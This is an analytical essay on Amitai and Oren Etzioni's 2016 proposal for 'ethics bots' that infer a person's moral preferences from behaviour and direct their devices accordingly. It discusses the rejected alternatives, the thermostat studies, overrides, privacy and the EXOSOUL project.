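# Amitai and Oren Etzioni's "AI Assisted Ethics" and the idea of personal ethics bots

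## The problem the 2016 paper sets and the answers it rejects

An ethics bot is a proposed computer program that infers one person's moral preferences, mainly from that person's behavior, and directs the person's devices to follow them. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, put the idea forward in 2016 in "AI Assisted Ethics", an article in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* (volume 18, pages 149–156). They wanted to know who should supply the values when a car or a thermostat makes a decision on its own and the law does not settle what it should do.

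Amitai Etzioni (1929–2023) spent the last four decades of his career at George Washington University. According to the university's obituary (GW Today, *In Memoriam*, 2023), he became world-famous as the leading voice of the communitarian movement, which stressed concern for the public good. Oren Etzioni was chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence from its start in 2013 until late 2022, and the University of Washington lists him as professor emeritus. He had also founded Farecast, which predicted air fares from patterns in past prices.

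### Decisions the law leaves open

The Etzionis use "smart instrument" for any AI-equipped device that makes many decisions without consulting its user. They call such devices autonomous, meaning only that the computer follows a complex algorithm in response to its surroundings, without human input at that moment. This definition doesn't require free will or moral understanding. A driverless car qualifies because it works out when to speed up, when to brake and how far to stay behind the car in front. Elsewhere in the article, the Etzionis make the stronger claim that these devices go beyond their programmers' guidelines and sometimes against them. Their argument doesn't need this claim, because even a car that never strayed from its programming would either stop for a hitchhiker or drive past.

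Most of their driving examples are about as ordinary as the hitchhiker. Should the car join a long queue or try to cut in? Should it let the engine idle at a stop sign? How should it react to another driver's road rage? In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, a companion article from the same year, they also ask whether a car that detects an accident should wake the passenger in the back seat. They mention the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but set it aside because the person at the switch makes that decision, whereas their subject is decisions that the instruments make.

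The law already supplies some of the values, and the Etzionis call this the easy part. Driverless cars, like human drivers, will have to keep to speed limits and safe distances. The Etzionis leave the remaining legal puzzles, such as whom to charge when a car breaks the law and whether a car may speed in an emergency, to a companion article, *Keeping AI Legal* (2016). There they distinguish the legal from the moral order by how a society chooses its values. Legislatures and courts settle legal values, but there is "no Supreme Court for ethics". They also explain why some values never become law. A community enforces the values it thinks too important to leave to choice, such as the bans on murder and theft, and lets each person decide whether to donate an organ, give to charity or volunteer. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (2024) similarly distinguishes "hard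 ethics", which may help to shape the law, from "soft ethics", which concerns what a person ought to do after complying with the law.

That explanation covers only some of what the law leaves open. A legislature may have deliberately left organ donation to the individual, but it is hard to believe that any has deliberately let car owners decide whether their cars should wake them at an accident, because nobody has had occasion to consider the question. The Etzionis observe in *Keeping AI Legal* that new technologies, from guns to DNA typing, have required some new legislation, so the boundary between what the law decides and what it leaves open will move as smart instruments spread.

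### The argument in steps

The Etzionis do not number their premises. Laid out in order, they are roughly these:

1. Smart instruments make decisions on their own, and many of those decisions have a moral side.
2. The law settles only some of them.
3. For the rest, the instruments need guidance from somewhere.
4. The other sources of guidance fail. These are the shared values of a community, moral reasoning by the machine itself, and a menu of settings for the owner to fill in.
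5. A program can infer a person's moral preferences, mainly from what the person does.
6. The owner's preferences should decide what the law leaves open.

So an ethics bot should guide the instruments that a person owns and operates.

The argument depends heavily on premise 4. The Etzionis admit that capable ethics bots do not yet exist, and they recommend even weak ones because they see nothing else that would work. Their case is therefore weaker if their list of alternatives leaves out one that would.

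### Shared community values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism* entry defines communitarianism as the idea that communities largely shape human identities, and that moral and political judgements should take account of this. Amitai Etzioni's *Communitarianism revisited* (2014) describes a more political version. He held that a good society balances individual rights against social responsibilities and the common good. He also held that such a society needs common formulations of the good, which individuals cannot be left to work out alone, and that the state cannot stay neutral about them. For example, a state takes a position on the good however it defines marriage.

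The 2016 paper first considers letting the community guide the car. On a communitarian view, the Etzionis write, it is essential to give smart instruments values that go beyond the law, because such values make for a good and civil society. But these values are hard to identify, because a person belongs to several communities and to a wider society, and these disagree. American courts tried to define obscenity by community standards, an attempt that the Etzionis count as a famous failure. Where people do agree, they tend to agree in the abstract. Many want to protect the environment but differ over what mileage to require of cars by 2030, or whether a car should idle at a stop sign, and a programmer needs specific instructions. Michael Walzer, a philosopher whom others labelled a communitarian, had made much the same complaint about universal values, which he thought too abstract to help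 with particular distributions. The Etzionis apply it to the values of a single community.

Some scholars would settle the matter with focus groups or opinion polls. The Etzionis reply that poll results vary with the choice of respondents, the wording and order of the questions, the setting (at home or at work) and even the race of the interviewer. The same people also give rather different answers when asked the same question twice. The Etzionis conclude that polls are not a reliable base.

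This is too quick, because unstable answers are a problem of degree, and pollsters can reduce it by varying the wording and repeating the survey. The obvious test case is the Moral Machine, an MIT Media Lab website that asks the public about trolley-style dilemmas involving driverless cars. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) reports that the site had collected over 30 million responses from more than 180 countries. The paper then objects that people's preferences are facts, that they may express only desire or prejudice, and that adding them up does not produce a moral justification. No improvement in polling could meet this objection. The Etzionis could hardly have used it, since the individual preferences that an ethics bot follows are facts too. But Amitai Etzioni had come close to it in 2014, when he wrote that consensus has great pragmatic value but little moral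 force, because a community can agree unanimously to shoot any stranger who wanders in.

Communities can also settle their values without polls, through what Amitai Etzioni called moral dialogue, the long, untidy argument about what is right that people carry on over dinner, at work and in places of worship. In 2014 he argued that most such dialogues end in new shared understandings, which then change behaviour, and he gave attitudes to women, minorities and the environment as examples. In *Keeping AI Legal*, Etzioni and Etzioni name moral dialogues as the means by which the moral realm chooses its values. "AI Assisted Ethics" leaves them out, perhaps because a dialogue runs for years and produces no document that a programmer could consult. That would not show that communities lack shared values, only that such values may be slow to form and hard to write down.

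### Machine ethics

Machine ethics is the project of enabling machines to make moral decisions themselves. The Etzionis object that a car cannot form moral guidelines from nothing. It would need to start with first principles and a guiding philosophy, perhaps a utilitarian one, which judges acts by the overall good they produce, or a deontological one, which holds some acts obligatory or forbidden whatever their results. Humans, too, start with values they take from the people who raise them, and they revise those values later.

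The Etzionis ask which principles a car should get and whether every car should get the same ones. They imagine a showroom with utilitarian, deontological and Buddhist models, and wonder whether buyers would understand what they were choosing without taking a few philosophy classes.

These questions fall short of refuting machine ethics, and a supporter could try to answer them. But even if a machine reasoned flawlessly from its principles, that would not settle who should choose those principles, and the Etzionis had asked who should supply the values. The objection applies best to machines that start from a stated philosophy. Machines might instead learn ethics by observing people, an approach the Etzionis took up only in a later article.

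### Menus of settings

The Etzionis describe a libertarian approach, in which each person defines the good and the state stays neutral. Applied to devices, it would mean a rich menu of moral options, plus an open-ended category for preferences not on the menu. They object to the work this would require of users, not to the principle, and they draw their evidence from privacy settings. Websites first offered a policy that users could only accept or reject, and later offered small menus. People already complained that Facebook's five main privacy settings were complicated, and a Google representative spoke of providing up to a hundred. Most users find that many choices overwhelming, and a household full of smart devices would multiply them. The Etzionis compare the result to the fatigue of a chess player who gives up looking for the best move and just moves.

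The multiplication is avoidable. The Etzionis claim that a single ethics bot profile can serve all of a person's devices, because people bring the same basic values to driving, shopping and giving. If so, a person could fill in one questionnaire and let every device consult it. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* describes similar work, which uses a questionnaire to draw out people's moral dispositions. A menu can also be very short. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019) reviews the "ethical knob", a proposed dial for driverless cars that runs from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. A passenger uses it to set how far the car should favour the passenger's safety over that of pedestrians. A single dial would not overwhelm users, but this one does not cover other choices, such as those involving queues or hitchhikers.

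Researchers still pursue this approach. In *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026), users give a robot an ethical profile with ranked dispositions, for instance one that puts emergencies first, and the robot uses the ranking to decide what to do when something interrupts its task. The designers acknowledge that users might be unable to specify profiles that meaningfully represent their preferences, which is a version of the Etzionis' worry. The function that weighs the options is inspired by utilitarianism, so the designers have chosen something like a first principle for every user, although they say they do not commit users to any single ethical theory.

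### Gaps in the elimination

The Etzionis describe their own answer as "a marriage between libertarianism" and AI programs. The person defines the good, and the program does the work that made the menu impractical. This is surprising from Amitai Etzioni, who two years earlier had criticised libertarians for ranking liberty above every other value. He had also argued that people absorb their community's values as they grow up and come to see what it prescribes as their own free choice. The companion article comes closest to reconciling these views by proposing that the community use the law to keep control of what matters most to it and leave the rest to individuals.

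The argument also assumes a preference for the owner's values earlier than the numbered steps suggest. After listing the difficulties with community values, the Etzionis ask whether there is any way to bring instruments closer to the ethics of their intended users. Someone who thought the community should decide would have asked for a better way to consult it. To that extent, the elimination relies on premise 6.

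They make one exception, conceding that some kind of polling may be unavoidable for instruments that a community uses, such as a network of cameras in public places with AI that picks out people who behave uncivilly. But if shifting answers make a poll too unreliable to tell a car whether to idle, it is hard to see how a poll could be reliable enough to decide whom a camera should single out. Perhaps they mean that polls are a poor instrument, to be used only when nothing better is available. That view is reasonable, but it does not rule polls out.

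The larger gap concerns defaults, meaning how a device behaves if its owner changes nothing. The Etzionis write that driverless cars are on the streets without any moral guidance. But somebody wrote the software that determines what a car does when it reaches a queue. Driving round the block to avoid a left turn is slower but safer than darting through a small gap in oncoming traffic. In *How Driverless Cars Think* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018), two Carnegie Mellon University professors made the general point that the technology does not dictate which value to put first, so the developer has to decide. Premise 3 therefore misdescribes the starting position, because the instruments already have guidance from their makers.

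Defaults avoid the objection to menus, because owners need to change only the settings they care about, and most will change none. In *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, Etzioni and Etzioni (2017) cite studies of retirement saving, organ donation and consumer technology in which the majority kept the default, and they conclude that settings cannot work. The same finding is equally a reason to think that whoever sets the default will decide for most owners. One may well object to a carmaker having that power, but that objection concerns authority, whereas the Etzionis had rejected menus as impractical. Their only evidence on the subject concerns the Nest thermostat. When Nest set the temperature up to two degrees away from what people preferred, in the direction that favoured the environment, many of them rejected the setting, though the Etzionis do not say how many did or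 how many kept it.

Regulators could also set the defaults, or forbid owners to change them. The 2019 review of ethics settings describes an argument that if each passenger picks the selfish setting, society may end up worse off than if a rule put every car on the setting that minimises harm. The argument is about crashes, but it also applies to idling engines, where each owner gains a little comfort and everyone breathes the fumes. The Etzionis could reply that a mandatory setting is simply law, and that their proposal begins where the law ends. That reply is weaker against a regulated default that owners may override, since they keep the final choice. The Etzionis hold that even weak ethics bots are better than none unless someone can think of a different way to guide smart instruments, and a default with an override is a different way.

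## What an ethics bot is and how it would work

In the Etzionis' full definition, an ethics bot analyses many thousands of items of information about one person's acts, some of it public and some from the person's own computers. When they test the definition on a real device, they require only that the program assess people's preferences and impose them on the device's controls. They knew of only a few very simple programs that did both.

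### From purchases to instructions

The Etzionis' main example is an environmentalist who buys recycled paper and local food, drives a Prius, gives money to the Sierra Club (an American environmental organisation) and never buys Styrofoam cups. The ethics bot collects these facts and concludes that the person highly values protecting the environment. It then instructs the person's driverless car to buy only environmentally friendly fuel and to run the air conditioning only in hot weather. In the 2016 paper, the bot also has the car idle its engine at stops. This must be a mistake, since idling burns fuel, and in their 2017 article the Etzionis have the car turn the engine off.

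To show how one profile could guide many devices, the Etzionis imagine someone who cares only about self-interest. The bot would send this person's shopping program to the seller with the lowest price and best quality, even if that seller polluted, paid less than the minimum wage or employed people in unsafe workplaces overseas. It would let the person's financial program give to charity only if the tax deductions covered the cost or the gift earned enough goodwill.

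Because people change, the bot should also update the profile at regular intervals. When it does, it would have to exclude its own decisions from the evidence. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, for example, an ethics bot has a person's financial program invest in green companies and make an annual donation to the Sierra Club. If the bot later counted that donation as evidence of its owner's values, it would grow more and more confident in its first guess.

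The Prius example also doesn't explain how the bot would work out what a high regard for the environment requires of a car, since none of the listed purchases concerns engines at stop signs. The Etzionis had found community values too abstract for a programmer to use, and one person's values can be just as abstract. A Prius driver may care about the climate but have no view on idling, or may make an exception to keep the air conditioning on. The bot could instead copy how its owner drives, but then the purchase of recycled paper would be irrelevant, and the bot would need separate evidence for every device.

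Another advantage the Etzionis see in a program is that it can check everything about a car or a charity, so they expect its choices to reflect all of a person's moral preferences. People look at a few features and ignore the rest. A donor may check what a charity does, whether it works locally and whether it has a reputation for honesty, but not whether its leadership has changed or how much it spends on itself. However, if a donor has never looked at a charity's expenses, the program can't infer from the donor's behaviour how much they matter, and would again have to supply the answer itself.

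### How it differs from similar programs

The Etzionis say that an ethics bot does much the same as the programs that choose advertisements for consumers by working out what they like. But an ethics bot uses what it learns on its owner's behalf, not to sell things. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, think the most feasible personal ethics assistant in the near term would be a recommender that took account of moral factors. A music service, for instance, might leave white supremacist bands out of its suggestions. The listener would still decide what to play, whereas an ethics bot acts for its owner and would, for example, turn off a car's engine without asking.

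An ethics bot infers its owner's preferences instead of having the owner enter them in a settings menu. Tesla already lets owners set the distance their car keeps from the car in front, and in their 2017 article the Etzionis accept such settings for a small number of choices. In practice, an ethics bot would also include something like a menu, because the Etzionis let owners see the bot's profile of them, add to it and overrule it. They expect this to be much easier than writing a profile from scratch. The profile is then a kind of default tailored to each owner. If it is accurate, the complaint that whoever sets the default decides for most people no longer applies. If it is inaccurate, owners will leave it uncorrected through the same inertia that keeps people on a manufacturer's default.

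An artificial moral agent makes its own moral judgements and acts on them. Etzioni and Etzioni insist that an ethics bot does not, because it extracts specific preferences from a user and applies them, without teaching the car a philosophy from which to draw its own conclusions. They are right that the car's aims always come from the owner, but less clearly right about the step from caring for the environment to turning off the engine, where the program judges what a value requires. The same problem arises in another example from the 2017 article. The law requires cars to yield to pedestrians, and the bot decides how much extra room to give them based on how strongly the owner respects other people. The owner has not said how much room that respect requires, so something else has to determine the distance.

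Other writers have proposed AI advisers that would make their users more moral. *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (Klincewicz, 2016) examines one designed by the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen. The user weights each value on a list from 0 to 1. One imagined user gives 1 to not harming others, 0.5 to obeying the law and 0 to protecting the environment. The program rates each possible action on each value, from −1 if the action fully compromises the value to 1 if it fully upholds it, and uses the weights to recommend an action. If the program simply multiplies each rating by its weight and adds the results, an action that harms nobody but is plainly illegal and polluting scores 1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) + 0 × (−1) = 0.5, and the pollution does not affect the score.

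This program advises a person, who then decides, whereas an ethics bot directs a device. Klincewicz objects that the adviser could not improve anyone much, because it takes its standards from the user. The example is John, a racist who sees a police officer verbally abuse a Chinese person and does not report it. John may give justice the maximum weight and still ignore advice to report the officer, because he thinks Chinese people do not count. The objection applies to the Etzionis' suggestion that people could also use their ethics bots for moral self-improvement, but not to a bot that only runs devices, since that bot is not meant to improve anyone. Whether John's devices should follow his values is a separate question.

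The companion articles of 2016 place the ethics bot in a family of "AI guardians", the Etzionis' term for AI programs that oversee working AI programs. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* describes several kinds:

- An interrogator would investigate why one manufacturer's drones kept crashing.
- An auditor would review the treatment decisions that hospital software recommends.
- A monitor would ride along in a driverless car to make sure that the car did not learn to speed from other drivers.
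- An enforcer would warn a military contractor whose computers hackers kept breaking into, and would alert the contractor's clients if it ignored the warnings.

These programs investigate failures or hold others to rules that the user did not choose. The article specifies that the ethics bot follows the user's values, not those of the owner, the programmer or the government. Elsewhere the Etzionis write of instruments that a person both owns and operates, and the 2017 article uses "owner" to cover users too. They would have to choose between owner and user for a taxi or a hired car, where the two are different people.

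The same article argues that a guardian does not have to be more intelligent than the program it oversees, just as a circuit breaker is far simpler than the electrical system it protects. This is plausible for a monitor that compares a car's speed with the limit, but an ethics bot has to identify what a person values, which is much harder than detecting an overload.

### Testing the definition on a thermostat

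The Etzionis' working example is the Nest thermostat, which more than a million people had used by 2017. It recorded a household's behaviour for a week to determine what temperatures the residents liked. After that, it used a motion sensor to detect whether anyone was home, keeping the preferred temperature when someone was and switching to an energy-saving mode when no one was. The Etzionis call it a very simple ethics bot that clearly meets both requirements.

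The thermostat meets the two requirements, but only because they mention preferences and not moral preferences. A coffee machine that learned how strong its owner liked the coffee would meet them too. The Etzionis anticipate the question of what a thermostat has to do with moral values. They reply that it lets people with different values have the temperatures they prefer, whether they are more or less environmentally conscious.

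Heating has a moral side, since it uses energy that others may have reason to want saved. But a household may keep its rooms at 62°F because the residents worry about the climate, are short of money or like cool rooms. A thermostat can repeat the setting without distinguishing these reasons. An ethics bot that used the setting to choose fuel for the car would need to distinguish them, because someone saving money wants the cheapest fuel and an environmentalist may pay more for a cleaner one. The Nest thermostat is therefore evidence that a device can learn and apply a setting, but not that a program can discover the value behind it, which an ethics bot must do if one profile is to guide many devices.

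The 2016 paper also credits the thermostat with reducing the community's total energy footprint, a claim missing from the 2017 article. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (2022), Brandon, Clapp and colleagues used two field experiments in California to test whether smart thermostats save energy. Their device was a Honeywell thermostat with software from Opower, not a Nest. Residents programmed its schedule themselves and could change the temperature at any time from a phone.

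The experiments covered 1,385 volunteer households. The experimenters offered free installation to a random half and left the other half with their old thermostats. Installation succeeded in 73% of the homes offered it, and the analysis corrects for the homes where it did not. Over 18 months, the researchers collected more than 16 million hourly readings of electricity use and almost 700,000 daily readings of gas use.

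They found little evidence that the thermostats saved energy. The thermostats lowered electricity use by an estimated 0.09% and raised gas use by 1.70%, and neither figure differs statistically from zero. Engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3% for electricity and 4.0% for gas in these homes. The gas result rules out the predicted saving, but the electricity result does not, because its margin of error is nearly 4% in either direction. The clearest exception was on 18 days when the utility asked its customers to conserve electricity, and homes with smart thermostats used about 4% less.

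Brandon and colleagues attribute the disappointing average to residents' behaviour. Most people programmed their thermostats promptly, and the typical schedule was in line with the Department of Energy's advice of 68°F for heating and 78°F for cooling. But they also overrode the schedule about 1.7 times a day, usually to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer. Households that scheduled more temperature changes than the median used about 8% less gas than the control group. The researchers warn against reading this as cause and effect, since households chose their own schedules.

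These experiments cannot show whether the Nest thermostat saves energy. Nest advertised savings of 10–12% on heating and 15% on cooling, but its study compared people who had chosen to buy the thermostat early with people who had not, and Brandon and colleagues doubt that the comparison was fair.

The experiments show that a device can obey its users without reducing the community's energy use. When residents turn up the heat on a cold evening and the thermostat complies, it has acted as an ethics bot should, even though the override cancels the saving. The Etzionis' definition requires only obedience, so a fall in energy use is welcome in homes where people want it but is not part of what makes the device an ethics bot. By the same definition, Nest was not acting as an ethics bot when it shifted temperatures to benefit the environment and many users rejected the change.

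### Overrides, self-assessment and Odysseus

The Etzionis promise that people can override an ethics bot at any point. *Keeping AI Legal* gives a good reason to want this, because passengers in a driverless car who see people trapped in a burning vehicle need to be able to stop and help. But the thermostat users had planned one temperature in advance and chosen another when they felt cold, and it isn't obvious which choice better expresses their values. In two suggestions relevant to this question, the Etzionis treat what a person does in the moment as open to correction.

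The Etzionis first propose that people use their ethics bots for self-assessment. Adolescents and people in psychotherapy often ask themselves whether they are good or do enough for others, and research suggests that people often rate themselves much too high or too low. An ethics bot could give them a more objective picture, including how they compare with others in their community and whether they are improving. Someone might learn that they gave less to charity over the past ten years than they had thought, and instruct a financial app to give more.

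This is an appealing use of the records, but it doesn't fit well with the bot's main task. A bot that inferred values only from conduct would conclude that this person places little value on charity, and would keep the donations low. It could not report that the person had fallen short, because it would have only their past conduct as a standard. To detect a shortfall, it would need the person to supply a different standard, such as an intention to be generous or the amount the neighbours give. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that an ethics assistant might similarly identify conflicts between a person's moral outlook and actions, but it would need some evidence of the outlook apart from the actions.

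Their other suggestion is pre-commitment, taking steps in advance against an expected temptation. Odysseus had his sailors plug their ears and tie him to the mast before the ship came within hearing of the Sirens. Similarly, an owner could set an ethics bot to make the car refuse any override meant for road rage, or to mute the horn if the driver blows it long, hard and often.

A car that refuses an override contradicts the promise, taken literally, that people can override it at any point. One could reply that the refusal carries out the owner's earlier instruction, so the owner's preferences still govern the car. But Odysseus's arrangement worked because he could not undo it while the Sirens sang. If an angry driver can cancel the instruction on the spot, it offers little protection, and if the driver can't, the promise is false. The Etzionis do not say how an owner would cancel such an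 instruction. A delay might be enough, so that a cancellation made in anger took effect the next morning. The promise would then be that owners can always change the bot's guidance, but not always immediately.

In *Keeping AI Legal*, Etzioni and Etzioni also accept limits that the owner has not agreed to. They note that free societies rarely stop people from modifying their own tools and usually punish misuse afterwards, but they propose a program that would assess each human override and overrule some of them. If a person took control and drove dangerously, for example, the car could steer to the side of the road and stop. This program is more a monitor than an ethics bot, because its purpose is to protect other people and uphold the law. Much road rage involves dangerous driving, so the monitor would deal with it whatever the owner had decided beforehand. Pre-commitment would then be needed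 only for conduct that is bad-tempered but legal.

The Etzionis also want every AI system to have an off switch, and a footnote in *Keeping AI Legal* explains how this fits with programs that overrule their users. People are subject to the monitoring program while they drive the car, but can escape it by idling the car or no longer using it. This leaves humans with the final say, as the Etzionis intend, but it is a much cruder power than overriding a particular decision, especially for someone who needs the car to get to work.

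### Privacy

An ethics bot would hold unusually revealing information about its owner, and the Etzionis acknowledge that this raises serious privacy concerns. They expect many people to encrypt their bots and to call for laws that treat reading someone else's bot without written permission like reading that person's medical record. They also point out that using a bot would be voluntary, so only people who thought the benefits worth the risk would have one. Besides, they argue, most of the information is already available. The data company Acxiom kept files on most Americans, with up to 1,500 items per person, and sold them to anyone who would pay. Since others can already use such data to sell products and promote politicians, the Etzionis think people have little to lose and much to gain by using it to make their own devices follow their values.

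The point about availability applies to only some of the data the bot would use, since the definition includes information from the person's own computers. It also doesn't apply to the profile the bot would build from that data. A record that someone buys recycled paper is fairly harmless, but an inferred profile of what that person cares about and would do for money is not. O'Neill and colleagues list reliance on sensitive moral data among the under-appreciated problems of ethics assistants.

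In its discussion of surveillance, the Etzionis' *Keeping AI Legal* calls for a ban on using non-sensitive information to infer sensitive information. Yet an ethics bot does this when it infers a moral profile from paper and cups. The Etzionis could fairly answer that the ban should stop governments and companies from profiling people without their consent, and that an ethics bot's owner has consented.

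The owner's consent does not cover everyone whose data the bot would need. A thermostat records when anyone in the house comes and goes, including people who have not agreed to an ethics bot. To tell owners how they compare with others in the community, the bot would also need some information about those people's behavior.

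## Whether moral preferences can be read from behaviour

The Etzionis want an ethics bot to learn its owner's values mainly from what the owner does, because they think behaviour is better evidence of them. The other methods they consider are interviews, questionnaires and mental exercises such as lifeboat ethics, in which people decide whom to take aboard a nearly full lifeboat. All of these rely mostly on what people say, and the Etzionis object that people have trouble putting their preferences into words and that, according to a great deal of data, attitudes correlate poorly with behaviour.

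Recent research supports the claim about attitudes. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that 47 people endorsed in a questionnaire with the values that their decisions expressed in written scenarios, and found only limited alignment. But a weak correlation does not show which of the two measures is inaccurate. It also means that people's conduct is as poor a guide to their stated values as those values are to their conduct. The argument therefore works if the bot only has to predict what its owner would do. If the bot has to follow what its owner thinks is right, the Etzionis need a further reason to trust conduct over words.

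One could supply that reason by defining preferences in terms of choices. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* draws on a behaviourist approach to decision theory, in which a person prefers one option to another if and only if they choose it whenever the opportunity arises. On this definition, conduct cannot misrepresent preferences. But it also follows that nobody can act against their own preferences, which is hard to accept where morality is concerned, since people often do what they believe to be wrong.

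### The churchgoer who plays golf

The Etzionis give the example of a man who says he attends church regularly. An ethics bot would detect that he often plays golf during services and parks at the church only a few times a year.

The bot would probably be right about his attendance. In surveys, 22% of Americans say they attend religious services weekly. Pope (2024), in *Religious Worship Attendance in America*, used location data from about 2.1 million American smartphones over 47 weeks before the Covid pandemic and found that only 5% of their owners did, even counting 36 weeks out of 47 as weekly. The data miss some worshippers, such as Orthodox Jews, who do not use phones on the Sabbath, and congregations that meet in schools or parks. But in a separate survey, 87% of people said they always or almost always take their phones to services. Counting visits on any day of the week, which would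 include parents dropping children at a church preschool, raised the figure only to 9%.

However, "I attend church regularly" describes what the man does. Location data can correct it, just as a pedometer can correct someone's estimate of how far they walk, but the Etzionis need a conclusion about his values, and several are consistent with the record. He may care little about worship and say otherwise to make a good impression. He may believe that he ought to go but give in to temptation on sunny mornings, which philosophers call weakness of will. Or his circumstances may explain it, for example if Sunday morning is the only time his elderly father can play. Pope found that cold and rain reduce attendance, and people's faith is unlikely to vary with the weather.

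More data would help with some of this. If the man stays at home when rain closes the golf course, golf isn't what keeps him from church. If he plays only with his father, the bot could detect that too. But a man who doesn't care about church and a man who cares and fails every week could leave the same record. The obvious way to tell them apart is to ask them. The man was wrong about how often he goes, but he could still be right about whether he thinks he should.

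The bot would need to know why the man plays golf instead of going to worship, because the right instruction to his car depends on the reason. If worship doesn't matter to him, the car should take him to the golf course. If he is weak-willed, he might want the car to refuse, as in the Etzionis' comparison with Odysseus. If he plays for his father's sake, he might want it to find an evening service.

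The Etzionis also want the bot to apply what it learns in one area of life to others. Pope's data suggest that this could reveal little about an individual. About 0.9% of weekly worshippers visited a strip club during the study, compared with about 2% of those who attended once a year or never. The difference is in the expected direction, but roughly 98% or more of both groups stayed away. Frequent worshippers were also less likely to go to the gym, and Pope warns that age and sex could explain many of these patterns.

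### Values that change

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, criticise an adviser proposed by the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu. Its users declare their moral commitments in advance and then receive advice that follows from them. Liu and colleagues argue that this wrongly assumes a fixed set of values, consistent across time and situations. An ethics bot also needs a similar assumption, because past conduct can guide a new decision only if the values behind it still apply.

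Values can change gradually or after a single event, and Liu and colleagues give the example of watching the video of George Floyd's murder. Users could update the adviser by hand, but they might not notice that their values had changed until they had already acted on outdated advice. An ethics bot's regular updates would not depend on the owner noticing, but a bot that learns from conduct would have to wait until the owner had acted on the new values often enough to form a pattern. As the bot became more useful and made more of the decisions, the owner would make fewer for it to learn from, and before long the main evidence left might be the times the owner overrode it.

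Regular updates don't address variation between situations. People's moral judgements depend on how a case is framed and on details such as whether the harm involved physical contact. Liu and colleagues cite models in which two systems in the brain jointly control behaviour. One attaches learned values directly to actions, while the other estimates each action's consequences. Their relative influence shifts with time, incentives and the complexity of the task, so a person may decide two very similar cases differently. Liu and colleagues infer that people are never free enough of bias to enter their "true" values into a machine. They also regard this flexibility as valuable, because people have to respond to new situations. An adviser that accommodated it would need to predict each user's priorities in every situation, and they think such a system might amount to artificial general intelligence.

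That last step seems too strong, because variation between situations can be regular. If a driver lets other cars merge except when late for work, a program with access to the driver's calendar could learn the exception. An ethics bot could learn such exceptions more easily than an adviser that relies on declared principles, because it observes the circumstances of each act. But the Etzionis would have to give up the idea of a single profile shared by every device. A bot that learned how its owner behaves in each kind of situation would have a large collection of habits, which might be little help in a situation it had never observed.

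### EXOSOUL

The Italian research project EXOSOUL closely resembles the Etzionis' proposal. It aims to build a software "exoskeleton" that mediates a person's dealings with digital systems according to that person's ethical preferences. Its researchers start each person's ethical profile with questionnaires and plan to refine it as the person uses the software.

In the project's first study, from 2022, 330 students at the University of L'Aquila answered questions about their moral outlook and personality, including honesty, conscientiousness and narcissism. The researchers excluded 13 outliers and sorted the other 317 into two profiles, 210 "virtuous" students and 107 "opportunists". They reassigned 98.7% of the students to the correct profile, but used the same answers that had defined the profiles.

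The researchers also ran a harder test, comparing the profiles with the students' digital conduct. The virtuous students reported fewer privacy violations, such as using a friend's photo without permission, fewer copyright infringements, and more caution, such as reading privacy policies. The differences were statistically significant but small. The profile explains about 8% of the variance in privacy violations, 9% in copyright infringements and 2% in caution. The researchers did not report these percentages, but they can be calculated from the published statistics. For two groups, the share is F / (F + 315), where 315 is the residual degrees of freedom, so the figure for privacy violations is 26.09 / (26.09 + 315). The percentages may overstate how well the profiles predict conduct, because they rely on self-reports, which the Etzionis distrust.

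Alfieri, Donati and colleagues (2023) write in *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World* that the project changed course mainly because of the first questionnaire's "poor predictive powers". They write that labelling people as idealistic or Machiavellian was neither necessary nor sufficient to determine how those people would act in specific circumstances. Their new questionnaire presents 13 short scenarios. In one, the machine that manages the queue at a post office breaks down and a clerk starts writing out numbers by hand. Respondents say whether they would stop to help, then rate from 1 to 5 how much four considerations influenced their choice: the consequences for others, the consequences for themselves, their personal experience and respect for the law.

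Alfieri and colleagues contrast their method, which asks people for their reasons, with the Moral Machine, which infers a preference from the choice alone. They ask because people can make the same choice for different reasons, which is also the difficulty with the golfer. In a pilot with 88 complete responses, 14 people said they would not tell an acquaintance that a damaging lie about them was circulating. These 14 gave the consequences for themselves an average weight of 4.36. People rated personal experience highly in almost every scenario, so that rating did little to distinguish one person from another, and the researchers plan to replace it.

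### From an answer to a decision

A questionnaire can guide a device only if its answers also apply to situations it did not cover. Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026), in *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, propose a formal way to extend the answers to such situations. They treat a moral preference as a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way under the right circumstances, much as a fragile glass tends to break when dropped. They keep three of the four considerations and replace respect for the law with compliance with social norms.

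In one scenario, ripe fruit hangs in a private park, the gate is open and nobody is around. The questionnaire's designer first describes the setting as a list of true-or-false features, such as "private property", and rates each available action on the four considerations. Users do not need to see these ratings. If a user chooses to take a fruit and explains the choice with ratings of 1, 5, 1 and 5, the program compares these with the designer's ratings for the same action.

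| | Consequences for others | Consequences for self | Social norms | Personal experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's rating | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | |
| User's rating | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | |
| Smaller of the two | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Larger of the two | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 12 |

The similarity score is the total of the smaller numbers divided by the total of the larger ones, here 9/12 = 0.75. This exceeds the example's threshold of 0.7, so the answer counts as consistent. The program then stores the disposition that, in this setting, this person chooses an action rated (1, 4, 1, 3) over one rated (5, 2, 5, 4). If the score had been too low, the program would have stored nothing. The formula is an advance on the project's 2024 paper, which left this check to an unspecified "oracle".

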